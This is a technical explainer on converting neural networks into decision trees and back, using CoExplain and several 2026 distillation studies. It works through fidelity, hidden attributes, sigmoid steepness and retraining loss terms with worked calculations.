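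A network needs only ten hidden neurons. Let s be the number of ones in the input. The neurons compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1) and so on up to ReLU(s − 9), and the output adds them with the weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. The result is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. For s = 3, for example, it is 3 − 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 1.

Because its tests can use s, EC-DT would turn this network into a tree with only 11 possible leaves, one for each value of s from 0 to 10. The tests are also easy to understand, such as "are there more than four ones?" How much the conversion loses therefore depends heavily on what the tests can refer to. The weighted sums in a trained network are rarely as simple as a count, but someone who knows the task can sometimes supply a useful combination of inputs as a separate attribute.

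Parity is an extreme case. In most tasks with named attributes, a few attributes account for most of the network's predictions, and a small tree can capture those predictions.

### How closely small trees match trained networks

CoExplain's trees are very small and match their networks well. The table below includes the average fidelity that Chen and colleagues measured over 350 trials in their user study. Each of the study's three tasks had only four or five attributes and two classes.

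Two recent studies distilled networks that control simulated systems. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied drones that exchange messages while searching for three targets on a grid. At every step, each drone moves in one of four directions or stays still. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that relieves overloaded lines in a power grid with 14 substations. It chooses among 219 actions, mostly ways of reconnecting equipment.

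| Task | Study | Possible outputs | Size of tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Chen and colleagues | 2 | depth 4, 16 leaves at most | 97.5% |
| House prices | Chen and colleagues | 2 | depth 4, 16 leaves at most | 96.8% |
| Heart disease | Chen and colleagues | 2 | depth 4, 16 leaves at most | 96.53% |
| Drones | Farooq and Iqbal | 5 | depth 10 | 91.2% |
| Drones | Farooq and Iqbal | 5 | depth 15, about 1,800 tests | 97.9% |
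| Drones | Farooq and Iqbal | 5 | depth 20, about 4,200 tests | 98.3% |
| Power grid | Dmitruka and Freivalds | 219 | depth 18, 100 leaves | 78.3% |

The drone results show that the benefit of enlarging the tree can shrink quickly. Increasing the depth from 10 to 15 cut the disagreement from 8.8 to 2.1 percent, but increasing it to 20 more than doubled the number of tests and cut the disagreement only to 1.7 percent. Even the depth-15 tree is far too large for a person to read as a whole. Farooq and Iqbal meant it for a program that checks safety properties. For human readers, they suggest extracting parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to risky situations.

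The choice of attributes mattered more than the last few levels of the tree. A depth-15 tree that used only the drones' raw observations, such as position and velocity, had a fidelity of 78.2 percent. Fidelity rose to 97.9 percent when Farooq and Iqbal added attributes they had designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range.

The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable, because agreement is easier to reach in some tasks than in others. If a network predicts a low income for 80 percent of people, a tree with a single leaf that always predicts low already has 80 percent fidelity. A tree with 97 percent fidelity cuts the disagreement from 20 percent to 3 percent, a reduction of 85 percent. The power-grid task has 219 actions, which allows more ways to disagree, and some disagreements matter less than others. The power-grid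 tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3 percent of states and one of the network's top three in 99.9 percent.

Part of the power-grid tree's disagreement with the network probably comes from its training data. For each state, Dmitruka and Freivalds sampled three actions from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with three different labels. They also trained a random forest on these data. Even with 190,628 nodes, it agreed with the network's most probable action only 63.3 percent of the time, possibly because it averaged over the contradictory labels.

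Low fidelity didn't hurt the power-grid tree's performance. In 100 test runs, it kept the grid running for the full three weeks 59 times, compared with 37 times for the network, and its average reward was 23 percent higher. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked poor actions at random, whereas the tree always made the same choice in the same state. Still, in one run the tree briefly pushed a line to more than 120 percent of its rated load. The simulator tolerates short overloads, and they don't show up in the average reward.

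The drone results show the opposite, but they are harder to interpret. Farooq and Iqbal's tree-based model captured all three targets in 43.8 percent of runs, compared with 48.2 percent for the networks in simulation. The trees alone may not explain the gap, because the model also approximates how neighbouring drones behave and sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one. The 43.8 percent figure is also puzzling because the same model met a requirement to capture all three targets with at least 70 percent probability over the same 200 steps. The collision figures are closer, at 0.3 percent for the model and 0.2 percent for the networks.

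### What the average hides

The tree's accuracy can differ from the network's by at most the share of cases on which the two disagree. For a network with an accuracy of 78.9 percent, the average for CoExplain's read-only condition, a fidelity of 97 percent shows only that the tree's accuracy is between 75.9 and 81.9 percent.

Where the tree and the network disagree matters a great deal to someone who reads the tree to find the network's mistakes. Lal and Mithal measured agreement on those mistakes separately. On the income task, a tree fitted to the network's labels agreed with it on 94.9 percent of all test cases but on only 85.5 percent of the cases that the network got wrong. Since the network's accuracy was 85.4 percent, the tree must have disagreed with it about four times as often on its mistakes as on its correct predictions. On the cars data, the tree agreed with the network on 95.1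 percent of all test cases but reproduced only 38.5 percent of its mistakes. The percentages suggest that the cars test set contained only about 13 such mistakes, so the 38.5 percent figure is rough, while the income result rests on many more cases.

Lal and Mithal attribute this to how such trees learn. Many of a network's mistakes on new cases come from accidental patterns it picked up in training or from regions with little data. A tree fitted to the same training data has little evidence of what the network does on those new cases. This is a problem for CoExplain's loop, where the user reads the tree partly to find the network's mistakes and can't correct those the tree doesn't show.

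A tree with high average fidelity can also fail completely on a small group. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 cases are people over 60 who work part-time and have investment gains, and that the network predicts a low income for all of them. A tree that predicts a high income for these 200 but matches the network on every other case has a fidelity of 98 percent overall and zero for this group.

Small trees are prone to this kind of omission. Isolating the group takes three tests on the same path, for age, hours and investment gain, which leaves only one more test on that path in a tree of depth four. CART also chooses its tests one at a time, and a test that affects 200 people reduces the average impurity very little. A small test set might not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 100 cases has a 13 percent chance of including nobody from the group. Reporting fidelity separately for the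 network's mistakes and for the groups that matter to the user would expose such gaps, but only if someone has thought of the right groups.

Farooq and Iqbal looked at where their trees disagreed with the networks. They found that 68 percent of the disagreements occurred when at least three other drones were within communication range, and 7 percent when another drone was at most two cells away. They think this explains why the collision figures stayed close while the target-capture figures diverged.

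When a policy acts over many steps, a tree with high average fidelity can still disagree with the network several times in a run. At 97.9 percent fidelity, a run of 200 steps would have about four disagreements on average. If disagreements were independent, only 1.4 percent of a drone's runs would have none. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound in which the probability of something bad happening under the network is at most the probability under the tree plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate. Here that gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, and they rely on simulations instead.

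### Fidelity outside the sampled data

Researchers usually measure the tree's fidelity to the network on held-out cases from the same source as the data used to fit the tree. The result describes that population and can be very different for another one.

Suppose everyone in the data with an education level above 13 also works more than 36 hours a week, and everyone else works less. A network that uses only education and a tree that uses only hours will then classify every case the same way. CART could split on either attribute, since both splits fit the network's labels perfectly, and a larger sample from the same population wouldn't help. If the model is later used in a town with many part-time graduates, the tree will classify every one of them differently from the network.

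CoExplain's study included a shift of this kind. Chen and colleagues trained the AI on one part of each dataset and gave participants a guideline rule based on another part. They divided the income and heart-disease data by gender, and the house data by whether the house was more than 50 years old. A tree can match a network on 97.5 percent of the people in one group and match it noticeably less often in the other, so a fidelity figure needs to be reported with the group it describes.

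Of Lal and Mithal's 12,802 exact rules for high income, only 553 applied to anyone in the training data, and these were enough to match the network on 99.2 percent of the test cases. The other 12,249 rules hardly matter as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but they describe what the network predicts for combinations of attributes absent from the training data.

The drone tree's overall fidelity could fall even if neither the tree nor the network changed. Suppose that drones have at least three neighbours within range in 20 percent of the test states. If 68 percent of the disagreements occur in these crowded states, the tree disagrees with the network 7.1 percent of the time there and 0.8 percent of the time elsewhere. If the drones then started close together and the share of crowded states rose to 60 percent, overall fidelity would fall from 97.9 to about 95.4 percent. The 20 and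 60 percent are assumptions, but Farooq and Iqbal warn that their results hold only for drones that start at random positions.

Fidelity is at least easier to check on a new population than accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires the true answers, which may not be known for years in the case of a loan or a disease. Fidelity requires only the new cases' attributes, because the network's predictions serve as the labels.

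### Trees that hide the attribute a network uses

A tree can match a network's predictions in nearly every case and still misrepresent how the network makes them. Suppose a network predicts income from marital status alone, and the tree may test only age. In a sample of 1,000 people, 485 are married and over 30, 485 are unmarried and 30 or younger, and the other 30 don't fit this pattern. A tree that tests whether age is above 30 matches the network's prediction for 970 of them, a fidelity of 97 percent. Anyone who reads the tree would conclude that the network predicts income from age and ignores marital status.

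CART would have split on marital status if it could have, because that split matches the network perfectly. CoExplain rules out the simplest version of this problem by giving the tree the same attributes as the network. Weaker forms can still arise when a network combines several correlated attributes, because a tree with few tests will keep only the most useful one.

Someone could also leave out an attribute on purpose. In *How Do I Fool You?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani studied a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They built explanations that agreed closely with the model's decisions but replaced these attributes with correlated ones. People with legal training who saw such explanations became much more willing to trust the model. A fidelity score can't protect against this, because the misleading explanation scores well.

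The power-grid study shows that a tree can unintentionally rely on different attributes from its network. Dmitruka and Freivalds used permutation importance, which shuffles one attribute's values across cases and measures how much this disturbs the model. The most important attributes for the network were the loads on the power lines. For the tree, they were the connections between pieces of equipment, and its first test is how one particular element is connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge that the measure can mislead when attributes are correlated, but the difference was large.

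They argue that relying on connections isn't necessarily a flaw, because engineers think about switching in those terms and may find such a tree easier to check. That is reasonable if the tree will run the grid. But if the network runs the grid and the tree is used to explain it, the tree would give engineers a wrong idea of what the network responds to. The tree may also fail when the same connections occur with different electrical loads.

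A more direct check is to change only one attribute. In the marital-status example, we could switch the marital status of all 1,000 people and run the network again. All of its predictions would change and none of the tree's would, which would reveal the hidden attribute. This check has the same weakness as Trepan's random queries, because some of the altered people will be unrealistic. We would also need access to the network and some idea of which attribute to change.

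### Does fidelity matter to someone who edits the tree?

Chen and colleagues worried that a tree with low fidelity could lead users to edit attributes that don't matter to the network. In their user study, they compared the trees' fidelity with the final AI's accuracy on two datasets, the data it was originally trained on and the data behind the guideline rule. They also compared fidelity with the tree edit distance from the AI's final rules to the rules for each dataset. Almost none of the trends differed significantly from zero. The exception was house prices, where accuracy fell as fidelity rose. They suggest that the more faithful trees were larger, and that users may have put less effort into editing them.

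Small differences in fidelity, around an already high average, had no clear effect on editing in this study, but this doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant. Suppose that each percentage point of lost fidelity lowers final accuracy by half a point. If most trees have a fidelity between 96 and 98 percent, they would differ by at most one point of accuracy, which would be easy to miss when the participants' own rules vary much more than that. At the power-grid tree's fidelity of 78 percent, the same effect would lower accuracy by more than nine points.

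A larger tree is usually more faithful but takes more effort to read and edit, so these two effects could have cancelled out in the house-price result. Chen and colleagues propose a further study with heavily pruned trees or a much more complex task. Pruning would both shrink the tree and lower its fidelity, so such a study would also need trees of equal size that differ in fidelity. Shifting some of the thresholds in a faithful tree would be one way to make them.

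## How is a user's tree turned back into a network?

CoExplain's parser converts a user's tree into a network by setting the weights directly, without training. Each test in the tree becomes a pair of neurons, and later layers combine the tests with numerical versions of "and" and "or". If each test outputs exactly 0 or 1, the network makes the same prediction as the tree on every input. But gradient descent can't adjust these hard tests, so Chen and colleagues replace them with sigmoids, and the network's predictions can then differ from the tree's.

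### Earlier networks built from rules and trees

KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks) is a system from around 1990 that turns written rules into a network and then trains the network on examples. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) describe the conversion. A condition that a rule requires gets a weight of w, and a condition it forbids gets −w. A neuron for "and" with n required conditions subtracts nw − φ from its weighted sum, and a neuron for "or" subtracts w − φ, where φ is a constant.

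For example, with w = 4 and φ = 2, an "and" of two conditions subtracts 6. If both conditions hold, the sigmoid's input is 8 − 6 = 2 and its output is 0.88. If only one holds, the input is 4 − 6 = −2 and the output is 0.12. An "or" subtracts 2, so one true condition is enough for an output of 0.88. KBANN then adds spare neurons and connections, and adds a small random number to every weight and bias.

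Sethi's entropy net, from the same period, starts from a decision tree. As Li and colleagues describe it, the first layer has one neuron per test. The second has one neuron per leaf, which computes the "and" of the tests on the path to that leaf. The output layer has one neuron per class, which computes the "or" of that class's leaves. Sethi then put in sigmoids and trained every layer except the first, so the tree's thresholds stayed fixed. Li and colleagues think such networks lost their appeal once researchers had better ways of designing and initialising deep networks. Those newer methods are designed to improve accuracy, though, and don't let a user write a rule into the network.

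Chen and colleagues name a later method, from Humbird, Peterson and McClarren's *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees* (2017), as one of their starting points. It uses a tree to decide how many layers and neurons a network should have and which neurons to connect at the start. The initial network is not meant to reproduce the tree's predictions. Most of its starting weights are random, and it doesn't include the tree's thresholds. For the income tree that tests education and then hours, the method would create a hidden neuron that receives both attributes, but the thresholds 13 and 36 would not appear in the network. That is acceptable when the tree is only a starting point for training, but a user who has just typed in a threshold of 13 needs the network to contain it.

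### The parser, layer by layer

Chen and colleagues illustrate their parser with a tree that compares two attributes, x₁ and x₂, with the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂:

```
x₁ ≥ τ₁?
├─ yes: class I
└─ no:  x₂ ≥ τ₂?
        ├─ yes: class I
        └─ no:  class II
```

The first layer has one neuron for each possible answer to each test. For the first test, the "yes" neuron has a weight of 1 on x₁ and a bias of −τ₁, so its sum is x₁ − τ₁. The "no" neuron has a weight of −1 and a bias of +τ₁, so its sum is τ₁ − x₁. A hard activation function turns these sums into 1 and 0. If x₁ is education and τ₁ is 13, a person at level 15 produces sums of 2 and −2, so the "yes" neuron outputs 1 and the "no" neuron outputs 0.

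This layout lets gradient descent move a threshold by changing two biases, which start equal in size and opposite in sign. Unless the software ties them together, retraining could change them by different amounts, and they would no longer define a single threshold.

The second layer combines the tests along each path. A path holds only if all its tests gave the right answers, which makes it an "and". The formula comes from the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1:

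p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

The result is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either is 0. Degrees of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. One neuron can compute this as a weighted sum with a bias of −1, followed by ReLU. For the path "no, then yes", the neuron adds the "no" output of the first test to the "yes" output of the second and subtracts 1. In a deeper tree, further layers add the remaining tests on each path.

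Some branches end early. The path that leads straight to class I has only one test, so the parser passes its value through the second layer with weight 1 and bias 0. ReLU leaves the value unchanged because the value is never negative.

The output layer has one neuron per class. Two paths lead to class I, and either is sufficient, so the neuron computes an "or":

p₁ OR p₂ OR … = min(1, p₁ + p₂ + …)

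With hard tests, the network reproduces the tree in all four possible situations:

| First test | Second test | First layer (yes, no, yes, no) | Three paths | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exactly one path equals 1 in each row, as in any tree, so the cap in the "or" formula has no effect yet. It can matter after retraining changes the weights.

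### Size and spare neurons

The parser gives each layer at least two neurons per test in the tree, and the tree's depth sets the number of layers. A full tree of depth four has 15 tests, so it needs 30 neurons per layer. Five such layers give the 150 neurons that Chen and colleagues report for their study. They give a figure of 20,460 neurons for an unpruned tree of depth ten, which is ten layers of 2,046. If those layers were fully connected, they would have about 38 million weights between them, nearly all zero at the start.

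A network with only the neurons needed to represent its tree would have little room to learn anything new. Chen and colleagues therefore add zero padding, which consists of neurons whose weights and biases are all 0 and extra layers that pass values through unchanged. The padding does not affect the predictions until retraining changes it. It is meant to give retraining spare neurons that can become new tests or paths.

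An all-zero start, taken literally, would keep most of the spare neurons from ever learning. Beyond the first layer, a spare neuron outputs ReLU(0) = 0, so the gradients for its outgoing weights, which are proportional to that output, are also 0. The gradients for its incoming weights are proportional to its outgoing weights, so they are 0 too.

Spare neurons in the first layer are easier to train, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, which lets their outgoing weights start to change. But these neurons all start identical and receive identical updates, so 20 of them would behave like one.

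KBANN's small random shifts are a simple remedy because they make the neurons different. Humbird and colleagues also draw the biases at random, and leave out unconnected neurons with negative biases because those can't learn. Chen and colleagues don't mention a random shift, though their software may include one. Even without a random shift, the tree's topology could change, because zero-weight connections between working neurons can learn normally. For instance, the "yes" neuron of the first test could gain a connection to a path that didn't previously use it.

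A new or retrained neuron also isn't limited to one attribute. It may end up testing a weighted sum of education and hours, which the next distilled tree can only approximate.

### Where the sigmoid network disagrees with the tree

Chen and colleagues write that parsing can "exactly convert" a tree into a network, which is true of the version with hard tests. A hard test jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat on both sides, so gradient descent can't use its slope to determine which way to move the threshold. The trainable version uses sigmoids in the first layer instead, so its conversion is not exact.

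A calculation from the paper's equations shows how large the difference can be. A case that falls 0.405 short of both thresholds in the tree above fails both tests, so the tree predicts class II.

| | Hard tests | Ordinary sigmoid | Sigmoid ten times steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each "yes" neuron | 0 | 0.4 | 0.017 |
| Each "no" neuron | 1 | 0.6 | 0.983 |
| Score for class I | 0 | 0.4 | 0.017 |
| Score for class II | 1 | 0.2 | 0.966 |

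With the ordinary sigmoid, the network predicts class I and contradicts the tree, because Łukasiewicz's "and" adds up how far each test on a path falls short of certainty and subtracts the total from 1. Each "no" falls short by 0.4, so the path to class II scores 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The direct path to class I has only one test and scores 0.4. Other things being equal, a leaf with more tests above it scores lower.

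To see how far the problem extends, write the sigmoid as σ(βz), where β is its steepness, and suppose the case is a distance m below both thresholds. Each "yes" neuron gives p = 1/(1 + e^(βm)). Class I scores p and class II scores 1 − 2p, so the network is wrong whenever p is more than 1/3, which happens when

m < ln 2 / β

The disagreement therefore runs from the threshold down to 0.69 below it for an ordinary sigmoid, and to 0.069 below it for one ten times steeper. It occurs only when both attributes are fairly close to their thresholds. If x₂ is far below τ₂, the scores are almost p and 1 − p, and the network agrees with the tree unless x₁ is nearly at its threshold. The errors here also go in only one direction, because class I wins in the network too whenever either test passes.

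Some disagreement near a threshold might be welcome. *Symbolic Pre-training, Neural Fine-tuning* (2023) argues for graded tests by describing a tree that labels people "inexperienced" up to the age of 24 and "experienced" after that, so that someone a few days short of the cut-off still counts as "inexperienced". Graded tests can express that people just either side of the cut-off are nearly alike. But CoExplain's network still has to output a single class, and in the example the grading mainly moves the user's boundary in favour of class I rather than making the network less certain around it.

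Changing the "and" formula wouldn't fix this. *Symbolic Pre-training, Neural Fine-tuning* multiplies the degrees of truth along a path instead. If CoExplain's network did the same, class II would score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and class I would still score higher, at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

### The units matter as much as the sigmoid

A distance of 0.69 is small for weekly hours but large for an attribute that runs from 0 to 1. If we parse the two-question income tree (education above 13, then hours above 36) with an ordinary sigmoid and keep both attributes in their original units, the network agrees with the tree on all ten people in the earlier example.

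Engineers often rescale attributes before training, as Humbird and colleagues did. Suppose we rescale education and hours so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the ten people, and rescale the thresholds to match. Person A, with education 14 and 45 hours, now scores 0.15 for high income and 0.46 for low. Even someone with the table's highest education and hours would score only 0.27 for high and 0.39 for low. The network therefore predicts a low income for everybody, so it agrees with the tree on six of the ten people and never uses the user's leaf for high incomes. Making the sigmoid ten times steeper restores agreement on all ten.

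Yes-or-no attributes have this problem even without rescaling. The income rules in the CoExplain appendix test marital status and investment gain against 0.5, so every value is 0.5 from the threshold, and an ordinary sigmoid scores a true condition only 0.62. Under a rule that predicts a high income for married people with investment gains and a low income for everyone else, a person who meets both conditions would score 0.24 for high and 0.38 for low.

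In deeper trees, the scores can all be 0. A path with four tests scores 0 unless the tests' outputs average more than 0.75. An ordinary sigmoid reaches 0.75 at a distance of 1.10 from the threshold, but an attribute that runs from 0 to 1 is never more than 1 away from a threshold in that range. A full tree of depth four would therefore give both classes a score of 0 in every case. The "and" neurons would all be off, so no gradient would reach the thresholds.

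The paper and its appendices don't specify the steepness of the sigmoids or the scale of the attributes. But participants' trees improved when CoExplain retrained the networks, so the software presumably avoids the worst of these cases through steeper sigmoids, larger units or some other adjustment.

### How steep should the sigmoids be?

Steeper sigmoids copy the tree more closely, but the network then learns from fewer cases. The gradient for a threshold depends on how much a first-layer neuron's output changes when the threshold moves slightly. The table gives the size of that change per unit, along with the disagreement zone from the two-test example.

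| Distance from the threshold | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.00000002 |
| Disagreement zone extends to | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

With β = 10, the sigmoid is so steep that cases at the threshold strongly influence how the threshold moves, while cases two units away have practically no influence. Suppose a user has set the hours threshold at 36 and the data would support 40. The incomes of people who work 38 or 39 hours show that the threshold is too low, but these people get almost no weight. CoExplain trains with Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Adam helps when the gradients are small for every case, but the cases nearest the threshold still largely determine which way it moves.

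The same equations give a steepness that is sufficient. Suppose a case's path has d tests and the case is at least m away from the threshold in each. Every test then adds a doubt of at most r = 1/(1 + e^(βm)). The correct leaf scores at least 1 − dr, while all the wrong leaves together score at most r. The network must therefore agree with the tree if r is below 1/(d + 1), which means

β > ln d / m

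For CoExplain's trees of depth four, β has to be above 2.8 when yes-or-no attributes are tested at 0.5. The same minimum applies to whole-number attributes if the thresholds lie halfway between consecutive numbers. At β = 3, cases one unit from a threshold still have a useful gradient, so for these attributes the parser could copy the tree on every case and leave the network trainable. Continuous attributes can take values at any distance from a threshold, so some cases will always lie too close for any fixed β, though fewer will as β rises.

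The steepness of the sigmoids can vary between attributes and change during training. An attribute measured in small units can have a steeper sigmoid than one measured in large units. Li and colleagues mention that Sethi later softened the entropy net's thresholds by adjusting either the weights or the slopes, which has the same effect as changing β. An engineer could also start with shallow sigmoids, so that distant cases can move the thresholds, and make them steeper as training goes on. However, the network would then copy the user's tree less closely at the start, when it is supposed to represent what the user wrote.

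Another approach is to train a network to imitate the tree instead of calculating the network's weights from it. *Trees to Flows and Back* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) introduces DSM-Tree, a method that teaches a network the tree's whole sequence of decisions as well as its final predictions. On most of the paper's benchmarks, the network's performance was within 2 percent of the tree's, and on a heart-disease dataset it was 3.7 percent better. These figures measure performance, not fidelity to the tree. Outperforming a user's tree isn't necessarily a success at this step, because the network is supposed to start with the user's rules, including any mistakes, before data is used to revise them.

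Chen and colleagues measured how closely distilled trees match their networks, but they don't report how closely newly parsed networks match user trees. It would be easy to check this before retraining by running both models on the same cases and counting the disagreements.

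## How does training weigh the user's rules against the data?

After the parser turns the user's tree into a network, retraining adjusts that network to fit the data. CoExplain lets the user limit this adjustment by choosing which parts of the network may change and how heavily the loss penalises departures from the user's tree.

### Updating the thresholds or the topology

Before they built CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 people write rules for the three tasks later used in the main study. Most preferred rules that made sense to them, even though the researchers had supplied more accurate ones. Participants often wanted help choosing thresholds, and some wanted suggestions about which branches to add or rearrange. CoExplain therefore offers two kinds of update.

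A threshold update trains only the network's first-layer biases, which hold the thresholds. It can change "hours > 36" to "hours > 38", but it can't add, remove or reorder tests. Suppose a tree has only the test "hours > 36" and predicts a high income above the threshold and a low income below it. One person in the data works 38 hours and has a low income. With an ordinary sigmoid, the network's score for a low income is σ(36 − 38) = 0.12, which gives a cross-entropy loss of about 2.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is −0.88, so a step size of 0.5 raises the threshold to 36.44. Examples of people with high incomes who work slightly less than 36 hours would lower it, and the threshold settles where these effects balance.

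CoExplain's actual steps are much smaller. Its learning rate is 0.01, and Adam usually moves a parameter by at most about that much per step. Moving a threshold from 36 to 40 hours would take about 400 steps, and moving a living-area threshold by 100 square feet would take about 10,000. Rescaling the attributes would avoid this, but it would make ordinary sigmoids copy the tree less closely, as the previous section showed.

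A topology update unfreezes every weight and bias, including those of the spare neurons. The network can then use an attribute that the user's tree never tested, or combine existing tests in new ways. CART distills the retrained network into a new tree, which the interface shows next to the user's own, with a list of the nodes that CoExplain inserted, removed or changed. The user can accept the whole tree or copy only some of the changes.

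Chen and colleagues write that a threshold update keeps the tree's structure, but also that CoExplain distills the retrained network with CART, which has no information about the structure of the user's tree and might put the tests in a different order. Reading the new thresholds directly from the biases would preserve the structure, but they don't say whether the software does this.

One participant's session on the income task shows how updates and edits alternate. The figures are accuracies on the training data.

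| Round | User's tree | CoExplain's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.02% | 71.77% |
| 2 | 68.64% | 71.89% |
| 3 | 71.77% | 73.77% |

In the first round, CoExplain made only four edits to the participant's tree. The participant accepted CoExplain's version after each round and edited it again before the second and third rounds. These edits lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and then by 0.1, but each time CoExplain's next update more than made up the loss.

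### The three parts of the loss

The loss that CoExplain minimises during retraining has three terms:

L = L_data + λb × L_behaviour + λt × L_topology

| Term | What it compares | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the network's prediction and the true label | cross-entropy |
| Behaviour | the distilled tree's prediction and the user tree's prediction | cross-entropy |
| Topology | the predicted and the actual edit distance between the distilled tree and the user tree | squared error |

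The behaviour and topology terms are the rule penalties, and the user sets their strengths, λb and λt, with two sliders. "Prediction Similarity" sets how closely the new tree should match the predictions of the user's current tree, and "Structure Similarity" sets how closely it should match that tree's topology. One participant lowered the structure slider to its minimum because they saw no need for the AI to keep the original structure. Another kept both sliders high so that the AI would keep using a particular attribute.

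The user can also restrict individual rules during a topology update. Edits to those rules then add more to the distance than edits to other rules, which discourages changes but still allows them. Locks, covered in the next section, prevent changes entirely.

The paper doesn't give the sliders' default positions or the formula that converts a position into λb or λt. The conversion matters because the terms have different scales. A cross-entropy loss is often below 1, while a predicted distance that is off by three edits gives a squared error of 9. With equal weights, the topology term could easily dominate the loss.

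### How far apart are two trees?

CoExplain measures the tree edit distance with an algorithm that Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published in 1989. It finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and changes that turns one tree into the other. Suppose the user wrote the two-question income tree from the first section, which tests education above 13 and then hours above 36, and retraining produces this tree:

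```
education > 13?
├─ yes: weekly hours > 40?
│       ├─ yes: high income
│       └─ no:  low income
└─ no:  any investment gain?
        ├─ yes: high income
        └─ no:  low income
```

Three edits turn the user's tree into the new one:

1. Change the hours threshold from 36 to 40.
2. Insert the test for investment gain above the low-income leaf on the "no" branch.
3. Insert a high-income leaf under the new test.

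The distance is therefore 3. No shorter sequence exists, because the new tree's two extra nodes require two insertions and the changed threshold requires a third edit.

In the user study, the trees distilled from the final models were on average 13.74 edits away from the guideline rules in the read-only condition, 3.13 when participants edited without AI help, and 6.64 when they used CoExplain. For comparison, a full tree of depth four has 31 nodes.

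The distance counts edits, regardless of how they affect predictions. Raising the hours threshold to 40 is one edit, but it changes the predictions for two of the ten people in the original example, B and D. Putting the hours test above the education test takes two edits but changes no predictions, because a prediction of high income requires both conditions in either order. The behaviour term would reflect the threshold change but not the reordering, so a user who cares about both predictions and structure needs both terms.

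Another problem is that moving a threshold from 36 to 36.01 counts as one edit, the same as moving it to 60. A single step of gradient descent will move nearly every threshold in the network slightly, and an exact comparison would count all of these as changed. Rounding the thresholds before comparing them would prevent this.

### When the data contradict a rule

How strong does a penalty have to be for a rule to override the data? The answer is easy to calculate if the penalty acts directly on the network's own output. Consider a region, such as one leaf of the user's tree, where 80 percent of the cases are positive but the rule says negative. If the network gives every case in the region the same probability p of being positive, the average loss is

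−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p) − λ ln(1 − p)

The first two parts are the cross-entropy with the true labels, and the last is the penalty for disagreeing with the rule. Setting the slope to zero gives 0.8/p = (0.2 + λ)/(1 − p), and so

p = 0.8 / (1 + λ)

| λ | Best probability of positive | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | positive |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | positive |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | tie |
| 1 | 0.40 | negative |
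| 3 | 0.20 | negative |

If a share q of the cases in a region contradicts the rule, the network predicts the rule's class only when λ > 2q − 1. This threshold is 0.2 when 60 percent of the cases contradict the rule, 0.6 at 80 percent and 0.9 at 95 percent. With λ above 1, the network predicts the rule's class even if every case contradicts it. A slider from 0 to 10 would therefore settle all such conflicts in the first tenth of its range, and moving it further would only make the network more confident in the rule.

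The formula doesn't include the number of cases. Eight positives out of ten and 800 out of 1,000 give the same p, although the larger sample is much stronger evidence against the rule. A statistician might instead treat the rule as a fixed amount of prior evidence, say ten imaginary negative cases. The best probability would then be 8/20 = 0.40 with ten real cases, so the prediction would follow the rule, but 800/1,010 = 0.79 with 1,000, so it would follow the data. This amounts to lowering λ as the region gains more cases. CoExplain's loss doesn't do this automatically, so the user would have to lower the slider as the dataset grew.

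The outcome also depends on whether the network can divide the region. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the negative cases, which make up 20 percent of the region, all work part-time. If the network makes one prediction for the whole region, p is 0.8/1.7 = 0.47, and the prediction follows the user's rule everywhere. A topology update could add a test for working hours. Among the full-time workers, who are all positive, p would then be 1/1.7 = 0.59, and the prediction would contradict the rule. The same slider setting can therefore preserve the user's rule throughout a leaf during a threshold update but not in most of that leaf during a topology update.

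### How does the behaviour term reach the weights?

The behaviour term in CoExplain's printed loss compares the user tree with the distilled tree instead of acting on the network's own output. CART produces the distilled tree, and gradients can't pass through CART.

The task from the second section, with the inputs 1 to 8, shows why. Suppose the network's boundary and the distilled tree's threshold are both at 4.5. If a small change in the weights moves the network's boundary to 4.51, all eight labels stay the same and CART returns the same tree, so the behaviour term doesn't change and its gradient is zero. When the boundary passes 5, the label of input 5 flips and the tree's threshold jumps from 4.5 to 5.5. The behaviour term is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Multiplying a zero gradient by λb gives zero, so moving the slider would have no effect on the weights.

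For the topology term, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent can't use the distilled tree directly because distillation happens outside the network. They don't explain how the behaviour term avoids the same problem.

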